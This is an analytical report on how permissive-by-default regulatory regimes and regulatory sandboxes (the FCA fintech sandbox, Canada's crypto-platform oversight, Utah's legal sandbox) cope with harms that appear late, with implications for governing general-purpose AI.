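# How permissive-by-default regimes have handled technologies whose harms appear late, and what that implies for general-purpose AI

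## What is a permissive-by-default regime, and when is a harm caught in time?

A permissive default makes an activity lawful unless the law specifically prohibits or restricts it. Someone who designs a new board game or phone app can usually sell it without asking any authority, and the state steps in only if something goes wrong. Prior approval, the opposite rule, bars anyone from selling or using a product, such as a medicine, until an authority has accepted evidence about it. Modern legal systems use both rules, and the choice between them for a new technology largely determines who must look for its harms and whether they look before or after the public starts using it.

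In practice, the difference is who bears the burden of proof. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the European Union (EU) intends to act when scientists suspect a danger but cannot yet prove it. Drugs, pesticides and food additives need prior approval, which the Commission also calls a "positive list" because anything not on the list is prohibited. The law treats these substances as hazardous until their makers show scientifically that they are not. While the health risk remains too uncertain, the authorities may not license a substance, except in rare cases for testing. Where no approval procedure exists, a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to show that a product is dangerous. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary of the same document, European consumers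 carry that burden in most cases. So despite its reputation for caution, the EU is permissive by default for most goods.

Precaution, which is easy to confuse with prior approval, concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts. A government can act on thin evidence whether or not it requires prior approval. It can let a product enter the market freely and still withdraw it on a well-founded suspicion of harm. Advocates of the permissive default, including Adam Thierer in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), call it "permissionless innovation" and rely on lawsuits, recalls and consumer law to deal with harm afterwards.

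### Arrangements between the two

Many regimes fall between these poles. The closest to the permissive end is after-the-fact liability, under which anyone may sell, and a seller whose product injures somebody pays later. This gives sellers a reason to be careful only if victims can still sue when the injury shows. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (EUR-Lex), including software and AI systems (Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, 2026). It ends a producer's liability ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years after if the symptoms of an injury are slow to emerge (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Even 25 years is too short for some diseases, because a person who falls ill thirty years after the product went on the market has no claim under the directive.

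A negative list sets a permissive default for a whole field by listing the activities that the government restricts or prohibits and leaving everything else open. Governments use such lists for foreign investment, for example, allowing investors to enter any sector not listed. Activities that nobody foresaw when the list was drafted are therefore open too, whereas a positive list would leave them closed.

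Under self-certification, the maker checks the product against published requirements, declares that it complies and starts selling. The maker has to produce some evidence, but nobody has to accept it before the product goes on sale. The authorities inspect later, if at all. Most toys reach European shops this way.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited, supervised trial in which selected firms serve real customers, often under relaxed rules. Sandboxes are less permissive than their reputation suggests. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched its scheme with *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a plan that described a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences. Firms still needed permission to enter the market, because providing financial services without authorisation was a criminal offence, as Ferguson (2016) noted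 in slides presenting the scheme. A start-up therefore had to obtain a restricted authorisation before testing and later apply to have the restrictions lifted. It also had to show that its idea was new, that consumers stood to benefit and that it needed the trial. Firms that already had authorisation could get guidance, waivers of particular rules, or a letter promising no enforcement action over the test. The FCA proposed to keep the right to close a trial, it could not waive EU law requirements, and its letters did not limit a firm's liability to its customers.

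A sandbox of this kind is a supervised exception to existing rules. It is closer to a licence to test an unapproved drug than to the freedom an app developer has. A clean record in a sandbox, where firms are screened, have few customers and are watched by a regulator, is weak evidence for opening a market without those protections.

### Why harm appears late

A late harm is one that people cannot or do not see until a technology has been in use for some time or at some scale. Harms can appear late for at least five reasons.

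Some effects are slow. Asbestos takes decades to cause illness, whereas cholera follows within hours of drinking infected water, which helped the physician John Snow trace a London outbreak to a single pump in 1854. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) draws this contrast in its review of past hazards. Financial effects can also be slow. For example, a loan made during a boom may look sound until the next recession.

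Other harms are rare. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most people, and even most institutions, that work with nuclear reactors or airliners will never experience a severe accident. Years without an accident are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Harms can also appear late because some emerge only at scale. One car's exhaust affects hardly anyone, but by the 1950s Los Angeles had so many cars that the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit identified their emissions as the source of the city's smog. A trial with a few hundred vehicles would not have revealed this harm.

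Harm can also come from interaction between systems. At Chernobyl in 1986, a dangerous reactor design combined with untrained operators and reckless operation, and the emergency response made matters worse. Studying the reactor alone would have revealed only part of that danger. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that current AI regulation is limited in the same way, because it treats risk as a property of the individual AI system.

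Finally, people change how they use a technology. Smartphones came to affect driving safety and adolescents' social lives through habits that formed after people bought the phones. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, such changes are most likely with innovations that create general capabilities open to many uses.

These reasons often combine, and testing helps with some more than others. A regulator can lengthen a trial to catch a slow effect or enlarge it to catch a rare one, though either change makes the trial more expensive. But a trial of reasonable size can't reproduce the traffic of a whole city, and no trial can cover a use that nobody has invented yet.

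### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

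Collingridge gave several reasons why control gets harder. Competing firms or countries concentrate on perfecting one version of a technology and stop exploring alternatives. Experts with a stake in that version shield it from criticism. Large, capital-intensive installations with long lead times bring economies of scale when all goes well, but very high costs if building them turns out to be a mistake. Politics also makes control harder. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and arrive later.

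Collingridge thought regulation could succeed despite his dilemma, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes. He recommended choosing technologies whose errors can be discovered and remedied quickly, and with a low "control cost", the cost of applying the remedy once the error is known. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and he wanted several options kept alive so that society never depended on just one. (Formal models of learning in economics support a similar preference for reversible choices.) Genus and Stirling complain that the literature constantly cites the dilemma but neglects these recommendations. They also criticize Collingridge for never explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it.

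Regulators have since done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and finds that they did fairly well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with most air pollutants. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where knowledge was poor but control was strong because there were a limited number of facilities, competent operators, layers of redundant safety equipment, and hardly any political opposition to strict rules as such. The hard cases were those in which the mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered, those in which the risk depended mainly on how people behaved, and "weakly defined" technologies, whose names cover many different things. The article lists artificial intelligence as weakly defined.

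On this evidence, the dilemma is a tendency that varies in strength from case to case, and a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. But the article counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if the damage in the meantime involves no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible. For AI, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

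### Four dates

If the strength of the dilemma varies, each case must be measured separately. Four dates make cases comparable: first use, first credible warning, first binding measure, and control of the harm. The response lag is the time from the first credible warning to the first binding measure. The comparison should also include how much damage built up between the dates and whether anyone could reverse it. A harm was caught in time if it was brought under control while most of the eventual damage was still avoidable and the damage already done could be repaired or compensated. Deciding what counts as "most" still takes judgement, even with these dates.

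The European Environment Agency used an earlier version of this yardstick. It asked the contributors to its fourteen case studies to identify the first credible scientific warning, the main actions or inactions that followed, and the resulting costs and benefits. Asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans) show how the dates are used.

| | Asbestos in Britain | CFCs |
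|---|---|---|
| First use | Around the 1850s | 1930s |
| First credible warning | 1898, by a factory inspector | 1974, by the chemists Molina and Rowland |
| First binding measure | Early 1930s, dust rules for factories | 1977 or 1978, US ban in aerosols |
| Control | 1998, decision to ban white asbestos | Phase-out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
| Damage | About 3,000 deaths a year by the late 1990s | Depletion of the ozone layer |
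| Reversible? | No | Slowly |

For asbestos, the response lag was more than thirty years. The first measure fell far short of controlling the harm, and the ban came more than sixty years after it. The ban stopped only new exposure. At the time of the agency's review, western Europe could expect 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over the following 35 years from past exposure. The European Commission concluded that, in general, people can reduce a risk of this sort only at the moment of exposure.

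Chemists warned about CFCs before anyone had measured damage. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the American ban on CFC aerosols to 1978 (the European Environment Agency gives 1977) and the British Antarctic Survey's report of its ozone measurements to 1985. The United States therefore acted three or four years after the warning. The European Community began in 1979 with a voluntary agreement, which does not count as binding, so the response lag has to be measured separately for each jurisdiction. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for more than a century, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, but the environmental institute IGSD, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025), describes the ozone layer as recovering. CFCs were probably caught in time, though only just, whereas asbestos was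 not.

The date of the first credible warning is the hardest to establish, because any warning that proved correct looks credible in hindsight. Snow's theory of cholera was correct, but London's Royal College of Physicians dismissed it as "untenable" at the time. The Commission offers a workable test, which is that governments should take account of a minority scientific view provided the people who hold it are recognised as credible and reputable.

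The European Environment Agency's collection is also selective, because every case in it is a "false negative", a hazard that governments had once taken to be harmless. The agency looked for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, and invited industry representatives to submit some, but found none it considered suitable. The collection can therefore show how long delays get and how much harm they do, but not how often permissive regimes fail.

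### The arithmetic of delay

A lag of two years may be harmless for a product that spreads slowly and disastrous for one that spreads fast. If exposure doubles every T months and the response lag is L months, then during the lag exposure grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If the number of users doubles every 6 months (T = 6) and the lag is 24 months (L = 24), the number grows by a factor of 2^4 = 16 during the lag. A product with 100,000 users at the time of the warning has 1.6 million when the first binding measure arrives. Because the lag is in the exponent, shortening it reduces the factor more than proportionally. Halving the lag to 12 months cuts the factor from 16 to 4. Slower growth has the same effect, so a product that doubles every 24 months grows only by a factor of 2 during a 24-month lag.

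If the doubling has been steady from the start, total exposure since launch, counted in user-months, grows by about the same factor. So in the example, roughly fifteen sixteenths of all exposure up to the first binding measure occurs after the warning.

L counts only the time from the warning to the first measure, and a harm that appears late also delays the warning. Suppose an injury takes D months to show and someone warns of it as soon as it does. Exposure then grows by a factor of 2^((D+L)/T) between the first injurious use and the first measure. With D = 12 and the other figures unchanged, the factor rises from 16 to 64.

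Real growth levels off once most potential users have the product, so the formula overstates exposure when lags are long. It also uses exposure as a proxy for harm. Where harm depends on scale or on interaction, it may grow faster than the number of users, in which case the formula underestimates it.

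## What can a fintech sandbox test detect?

Exposure grows for as long as an injury goes unnoticed. A trial could shorten that time if it revealed the injury before the product reached the general public. Regulators of fintech, the use of new technology in financial services, have tried to do this with sandboxes. The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in 2016, and more than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its services for innovative firms.

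### From application to exit

Besides showing novelty, consumer benefit and need, an applicant must fall within the FCA's remit and be ready to test, which usually means having built a working version. In its 2022 guide, the FCA rules out taking deposits, underwriting insurance and running a trading venue because it considers them too complex. An insurer may collect premiums for years before it learns from claims that it charged too little, so the sandbox excludes at least one business prone to late harm.

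The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the current procedure. Staff screen each application within two to three weeks, and a panel of senior decision-makers then takes another eight to twelve weeks to review those that remain. An accepted firm spends about four weeks preparing the test with a case officer. Any restricted authorisation comes with legally binding limits, for example on the number or type of customers. The test normally runs for around six months, and the firm submits a final report on the results within three months of finishing.

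The firm also needs a testing plan, which under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* covers the timetable, the measures of success, the limits on customers or transactions, the safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy. The same standards explain the six months. The FCA wanted tests long enough to produce "statistically relevant data", and most of the stakeholders at an FCA event thought three to six months was appropriate for a trial, but they were not judging how long an injury takes to show.

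Retail customers keep their ordinary protections during a test. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they can turn to the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. In 2015 the FCA considered having customers give informed consent instead, as patients do in clinical trials, but it kept that option for sophisticated customers only. It saw that less experienced customers might not understand which rights they were giving up. It also expected cautious people to stay away and the rest to behave differently because they knew about the test, both of which would distort the results. Some of the distortion probably remains, since firms recruit their own test customers, and people who sign up early for a new financial app are unlikely to resemble those who join once it is widely used.

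### Who was admitted

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of the 50 had tested or were testing when it published the report. The other nine could not test, for reasons that included failing to secure agreements with partners. Banks also refused accounts to several sandbox firms, especially those using distributed ledgers (the type of shared database used for cryptocurrencies), and some of these firms could not test as planned.

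Three quarters of the firms in the first cohort of the FCA's sandbox completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. Around a third of the firms that tested used what they had learned to change their business model significantly before launching. The FCA counts this as a success, and for the firms it probably was. But it also means the public sometimes received a different product from the one tested, so a test that found no problems is weaker evidence about the product that launched.

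Later figures come from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts (2016–17) | 146 | 50 (55 in the 2026 figures) |
| Launch to December 2023 | 629 | 172 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 |

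The periods overlap, so the rows cannot be summed, and some of the most recent applications may still be waiting for a decision. Acceptance does not always lead to a test. According to the FCA, only 44% of the wholesale finance firms accepted into the sandbox, which do not deal directly with retail customers, went on to test.

Up to 2023, the FCA accepted about 27% of applications. In its *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, the rate is 13%. The FCA explains there that it often turns away peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to one another through a website, and "buy now, pay later" credit, because these products have become conventional or their benefit to consumers is unclear. It has good reason not to give a scarce place to a familiar product. But as a result, the sandbox examines products while they are new and small, and some harms appear only once a product has become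 ordinary and millions of people use it.

### The harms that the safeguards addressed

Every sandbox firm must have an exit plan so that it can close the test at any point with as little damage to customers as possible. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product. Its 2017 review and *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of its support for innovative firms, describe several of these safeguards.

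Some firms sent money abroad by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. The money could go missing on the way, so in many of these tests the FCA required the firm to guarantee a full refund. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the house's market value interest-free. The firm could run out of money to keep that promise, so the FCA made it hold more capital than the rules normally required. Laka, a bicycle insurer, charged customers at the end of each month based on the claims settled that month, and it capped the bill in case claims were high.

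Customers may not be able to tell when automated investment or debt advice, often called robo-advice, is unsuitable. In most tests of robo-advice, a qualified adviser checked what the algorithm produced. In one test, the adviser was present when the customer received the advice and could correct it first. In another, the customer received an automatic report immediately but was told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable.

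These safeguards dealt with real dangers and were cheap compared with repairing the damage later, but they all addressed harms that somebody had already thought of. A refund guarantee protects a customer whose transfer disappears, but it does nothing about a problem that neither the firm nor its case officer has imagined. Effective safeguards also make harm harder to observe. If an adviser corrects every bad recommendation, no customer suffers from one, and that tells us little about what would happen without the adviser.

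The adviser's corrections are informative, though. Suppose that the adviser has to change 25 recommendations out of 500. The firm then has a usable estimate of how often its algorithm goes wrong, long before any customer loses money, and it can use the corrections to repair the algorithm. Counting errors in this way is far more efficient than waiting for injuries. Its weakness is that the count includes only the errors that an adviser can recognise on the day. (The FCA now also runs a separate programme of live tests for AI, whose second cohort began testing in April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026).)

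Tests also work well for effects that are frequent and appear quickly. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa and found that every transfer arrived within an hour, the fastest in about two minutes, at a better rate than any of the competitors it checked. Such trials also exposed practical problems, including swings in the value of the digital currency and uncertain transfer times. The bank HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app with rules to help people save. The FCA's behavioural economists helped prepare the trial so that its findings would be statistically significant, and users saved around 20% more than similar people outside it. Almost everyone who uses a savings app produces a result each month, so six months and a moderate number of customers can be enough to measure an effect.

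### What a clean record proves

Rare harms are a different matter. Suppose that n customers take part in a test and that each has the same probability p of suffering a certain harm during it, independently of the others. The probability that nobody suffers it is

(1 − p)^n

If the test ends without a single case, p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

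(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test with 500 customers finds no harm, it still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a harm rate of about 3/500, or 0.6%. If the firm later serves a million people under the same conditions, that rate would mean about 6,000 people harmed.

| Customers in the test, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Possible victims per million customers |
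|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The last column gives the worst case still compatible with the test, and the true number may well be zero. The table shows a tension in the FCA's standards, which call for a strict limit on the size of a test but also for enough customers to yield statistically relevant data. A test can meet both requirements if the effect is common. To detect a harm that affects one customer in ten thousand, however, a firm would need about 30,000 customers, which is hard to describe as a small-scale test.

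Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only if somebody notices every case. If the firm learns of only a fraction r of victims, the bound rises to 3/(r × n). With 500 customers and one victim in five coming to light, it is 3% instead of 0.6%. Unsuitable advice and unfair charges are likely to go unreported, since the victims may never learn that they lost anything.

The formula also assumes that the harm would not occur without the product, but many financial harms would. Some borrowers fall behind on any loan, so a tester has to find out whether the new product makes this more common. If 5% of borrowers normally fall behind and the product raises the figure to 6%, then by a standard calculation the tester needs roughly 8,000 customers in each of two groups, one with the product and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

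Another strong assumption is that harms to different customers are independent. Borrowers may default together in a recession, and a payment firm's customers may all lose access to their money on the day its bank closes the firm's account. For shocks like these, a sample of 500 customers is much closer to one observation than to 500. If such a shock comes once in ten years on average, a six-month test has about a 5% chance of including one, and recruiting more customers does not raise that chance.

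### Harms slower than the test

The length of the test sets a harder limit. Let F be the share of eventual injuries that show within the test period, and suppose that all the customers join on the first day. The test then sees harm at a rate of p × F, and the upper bound on the true rate becomes

3/(n × F)

If one injury in ten shows within six months, then F = 0.1 and a clean test with 500 customers gives a bound of 6%. A larger test could detect rarer injuries, but only if some of them show within the six months. If none do, F is zero and the test sets no bound, even with five million customers.

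Some products tested in the sandbox could harm customers long after the test ends. The firm 1825, part of the Standard Life group, tested an automated tool that advised people approaching retirement on how to draw on their pensions and other assets. An adviser can judge within six months whether the recommendations follow the rules and look sensible, but it will take another twenty years or so to find out whether a customer runs out of money at 85.

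A sandbox also can't reveal harms that depend on scale. In 2015 the FCA said it would have to limit the scale of testing so that the tests did not endanger the financial system. The limit is sensible, but it means that a danger to the financial system can't appear during a test. A firm may also behave differently once the case officer has gone and the customer limits have been lifted, although the FCA expects some safeguards to continue after testing.

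A sandbox test can catch common faults that appear quickly, and it gives the regulator an early look at how a product works. It puts only a weak upper bound on the rate of rare harms, and it provides almost no evidence about harms that develop slowly or depend on scale.

### What the evaluations measured

Economists have evaluated the sandbox, with encouraging results. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, asked whether entering it helps a young firm to raise money. They could not simply compare sandbox firms with all others, because the FCA picks firms that it considers promising. They used the fact that firms entered in five cohorts between 2016 and 2019, and compared those that had already entered with those that would enter later. Their main sample contained 56 firms, which they followed quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. In simplified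 form, they estimated

funding = β × (already in the sandbox) + firm effect + quarter effect + error

The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as their line of business, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all firms at once, such as an investment boom. The coefficient β measures the remaining difference associated with the sandbox.

After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 for an average-sized deal. The probability of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. Because firms raised nothing in most quarters, the 15% combines more frequent funding with larger amounts. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

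As a check, Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 of the firms to 158 similar fintech firms that never entered the sandbox, and their estimate of the increase in capital barely changed. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, against about 60% of the matched firms. The sandbox firms' chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter roughly doubled after entry, from 0.8% to 1.6%. The gains in funding were largest for small and young firms and for money from foreign or first-time investors, which suggests that the regulator's involvement reassured investors who knew little about the firm. The gains were smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law, presumably because those firms needed less guidance from a case officer.

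The researchers point out that entry was not random. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected firms, so the comparison group may include some of them. A firm might also time its application to coincide with a promising new product. The researchers found no sign that firms were already raising more money before they entered, which makes such timing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The economists Thomas Hellmann, Alexander Montag and Nir Vulkan studied whether the sandbox had spillover effects on fintech firms outside it. Like the funding study, their work concerns the industry's growth and does not measure harm to consumers.

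The funding study leaves out effects on consumers and financial stability partly for lack of data. Cornelli and colleagues say that the sandbox was too recent to assess these effects, and that there were no systematic figures on firms' revenues or customers. They could observe investment deals, company registrations and patents, which describe the firm but would not show whether customers had received bad advice or paid too much. A firm's survival might even be misleading, since quietly overcharging customers may help it last longer.

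The FCA's own evaluation in 2019 had the same gap. It found that 76% of the first cohort's firms were still active about two years later, compared with 57% of the firms the FCA had turned down. The FCA was careful not to claim that the sandbox had caused the difference. The evidence on consumers was mainly case studies of useful products. The nearest check on what customers received was a review of two robo-advice firms that another FCA unit had supported. Supervisors read a sample of the firms' recommendations and were broadly satisfied, though they wanted clearer wording and better disclosure of costs. The FCA said only that it "may monitor" complaints, breaches of conduct rules and firm failures in future.

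The funding results also matter for late harm. If a place in the sandbox makes it easier for a young firm to raise money to grow, its product may spread faster after a test that could not have revealed its slow or rare harms. In the earlier formula, the doubling time T would get shorter while the delay D before the injury shows would stay the same. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, but the possibility makes supervision in the years after the test more important.

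### Watching firms after authorisation

The FCA came to a similar view about new firms in general. In 2021 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, announced a "regulatory nursery" that would keep the regulator in close contact with firms straight after authorisation so that it could step in earlier. Until then, Rathi said in Finextra's *FCA to introduce regulatory nursery for newly licenced firms*, a newly authorised firm was "treated in the same way as a firm with a long track record". Some firms that had received the FCA's innovation support were an exception and got a year of dedicated supervisory help.

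A pilot with 32 firms ran from October 2021 to March 2022, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA expands work with newly authorised firms* (2022). Regulation Tomorrow's *Early and High Growth Oversight* (2022) lists problems that supervisors found. Some firms broke the rules on advertising financial products. Others had permissions they did not use or had applied for the wrong ones, and firms' revenues often differed widely from their forecasts. Some had changed their business model and no longer knew which requirements applied to them. A six-month sandbox test would probably miss several of these problems, because they arise when a firm starts trading fully.

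In April 2022 the FCA made the scheme permanent under the name Early and High Growth Oversight. The FCA chooses the firms itself, and its *Early and High Growth Oversight* gives the capacity as up to 300 newly authorised or growing firms. The scheme is a form of post-market surveillance, the organised collection of data on harm after a product is in use, but it collects information mainly about firms and only indirectly about their customers.

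More recently, the FCA has tried to identify firms when exposure is rising fastest. Between July 2025 and March 2026, it worked with 15 fast-growing firms in asset management, wealth management and payments. It found them by looking for rapid changes in revenue, spending and staff numbers, and for changes in permissions or ownership. The FCA's *High-growth firms* (2026) reports that governance at some of these firms had not kept pace with the business. Some had acquired new kinds of customers without updating their policies, and some had outdated or impractical wind-down plans. Some also paid too little attention to whether customers were getting fair value, which the FCA said increased the risk of foreseeable harm.

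Growth is a sensible trigger for review because a given delay would do the most damage at growing firms. It would help less with a well-run firm whose product harms people slowly. Such a firm might come under review as it grew and then pass, because its board, controls and finances would be in order. To find the harm, supervisors would need to follow customers long enough for it to appear and compare them with similar people who had not bought the product. The FCA plans to use the pilot to consider how data could help it spot emerging risks earlier.

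## Did regulators who ran sandboxes act before harm spread?

A sandbox might help with late harm even when its tests can't reveal it. A regulator gets to know the firms and the technology while supervising tests, so it may later recognise trouble sooner and act faster. The FCA's evaluations can't confirm this, because they tracked firms and included little about customers. Researchers have looked more closely at consumers in two North American sandboxes. In Canada, securities regulators used a sandbox to develop their approach to platforms for trading cryptoassets such as Bitcoin. In Utah, the state's Supreme Court let businesses owned or staffed by people who are not lawyers provide legal services.

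### Canada's crypto trading platforms

Canada's provinces regulate securities separately and coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), which ran the sandbox. Customers of a crypto platform usually leave their cash and cryptoassets with the platform, so dishonest or careless managers can lose it all. This happened in 2019 at the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX and in 2022 at the much larger FTX. In *Sandbox Fictions*, the law professor Douglas Sarro considers such losses the most significant risk that the platforms pose to consumers, and he concludes that Canada's regulators reduced that risk.

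Sarro is less impressed with the regulators' foresight. They tended to act on a danger only if it resembled one they knew from conventional securities trading, or once it had hurt consumers badly enough to draw public attention to their apparent inaction. The danger to customers' assets met both conditions. Stockbrokers also hold their clients' property, so the regulators had old rules to adapt, and QuadrigaCX had shown what could go wrong. This fits the earlier finding that regulators cope well with a new technology if it causes harm in a familiar way. If a danger were peculiar to cryptoassets, regulators would have no such rules to adapt, and on Sarro's account they would probably act only after it had hurt people.

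The regulators also had to establish that they had jurisdiction over the platforms. Bitcoin is not itself a security, but they argued that a customer who buys it and leaves it with the platform holds a contractual right to later delivery, and that this right is a security or a derivative (Clements 2021, *Emerging Canadian Crypto-Asset Jurisdictional Uncertainties and Regulatory Gaps*). No other country's securities regulator had yet taken that position. Clements welcomed the regulators' position but thought it incomplete. A new product can gain many customers while officials work out which law covers it, and a sandbox does not remove this source of delay. In Canada, the legal claim had to come before the sandbox could attract platforms because, as Sarro points out, they had a reason to enter only if the ordinary rules prohibited what they were doing.

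### Dating two of the cases

The four dates show how quickly the regulators acted on customers' assets and on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the US dollar.

| | Loss of customers' assets | Trading in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 2010s | By 2023 at the latest |
| First credible warning | 2019 at the latest (QuadrigaCX) | After the platform failures of 2022 |
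| First binding measure | August 2020, for one platform | Terms for individual platforms, not enforced in 2023 and 2024 |
| Control | Partial | Rules still unsettled in August 2026 |

In March 2019 the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) and the body that oversaw investment dealers published a consultation paper on regulating crypto trading. Ontario's regulator allowed the first regulated platform, run by Wealthsimple, to operate through the sandbox in early August 2020, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper. The response lag was about 17 months, counted from the consultation.

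That was quick compared with the response to asbestos, but the decision bound only Wealthsimple. *Canadian Securities Administrators and IIROC introduce novel interim regulatory approach* (DeCosimo and Rammohan, 2021) reports that interim guidance for platforms in general followed on 29 March 2021. Several large platforms failed in 2022. In February 2023, almost four years after the consultation, the CSA told all unregistered platforms to sign stricter undertakings or stop operating in Canada. The law firm Dentons describes these terms as a response to the solvency problems of 2022.

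The lag is even longer if the first warning is dated to 2014, when the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed after losing its customers' bitcoins. That was more than six years before the Wealthsimple decision. A Canadian regulator could reasonably have treated the collapse as a credible warning about any platform that held its customers' assets.

The sandbox did not shorten this lag much. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* shows that the sandbox was admitting firms by October 2016 and took in the manager of a cryptocurrency fund in January 2018. When QuadrigaCX failed, the sandbox had been running for more than two years, but no crypto trading platform was yet operating under its terms. QuadrigaCX did its damage outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's supervisors could not learn from it.

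The regulators acted too late for QuadrigaCX's customers, but probably in time for people who joined a regulated platform after August 2020. Those people had better protection when the failures of 2022 came. Canadians who used unregistered platforms had to wait until 2023 for better protection.

The response to stablecoins is harder to date because the regulators didn't enforce their stated position. Blakes' *CSA Gets Tougher on Unregistered Crypto Trading*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that after the failures of 2022 the CSA announced that stablecoins might be securities or derivatives. The CSA's public statements suggested that platforms which let customers trade them were breaking the terms of their permission, yet Sarro found that the regulators tolerated the trading throughout 2023 and 2024. They may have had good reasons, since a sudden halt could have hurt customers who already held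 the tokens. But a measure that the regulator doesn't apply should not count as the end of the response lag. In August 2026 a federal Stablecoin Act had still not come into force, and Blakes' *Trading in Stablecoins in Canada* (2026) describes another route to permission that Ontario's regulator had just opened through an individual decision.

### Temporary terms that stayed

A sandbox is supposed to end, and the firm then either meets the general rules or helps the regulator rewrite them. In Canada, the regulators kept supervising platforms through individual waivers long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. Sarro counted 19 platforms operating this way. The waivers' terms sometimes differed, and the regulators did not publicly explain why. Wealthsimple received new decisions in 2021 and 2023. The platform Newton's *Crypto Asset Statement* cites a decision dated 25 March 2026,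 almost ten years after the sandbox began admitting firms.

Individual waivers help when harm may appear late, because a regulator can amend one faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But a lesson learned at one platform protects customers of the other 18 only if the regulator changes those platforms' waivers too. Outsiders also find it hard to compare results across firms that operate under different conditions.

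A waiver can weaken the remedies that a permissive default relies on. The crypto trading platform Newton tells customers that it uses an exemption from the duty to publish a prospectus, the detailed document that normally accompanies a new investment. It also tells them that the statutory rights to claim damages or cancel a purchase would not apply to a misrepresentation in its statement about a cryptoasset. A customer who learns years later that the statement was misleading therefore has fewer ways to recover their money.

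### Utah's legal-services sandbox

American states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice or own law firms. Many people can't afford a lawyer, so in August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened the country's first legal sandbox. It planned a two-year pilot but later extended it until 2027. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) is the main source on the results. The researchers work with IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that has a stake in the outcome because it developed the model on which Utah largely based its scheme. They are, however, frank about what the data lack.

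Utah did something that few regulators do and wrote down in advance which harms it was looking for. In their companion volume on how the scheme works, Cornett and colleagues list three:

- The client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- The client fails to exercise legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice.
- The client buys an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

The institute's original model also counted overpaying for a service and never seeking legal help as harms. It defined a bad result as one worse than the client would have achieved with the next best alternative. Utah dropped that comparison from its definition, but under its guiding principles the regulator should still judge risk relative to the legal services already available.

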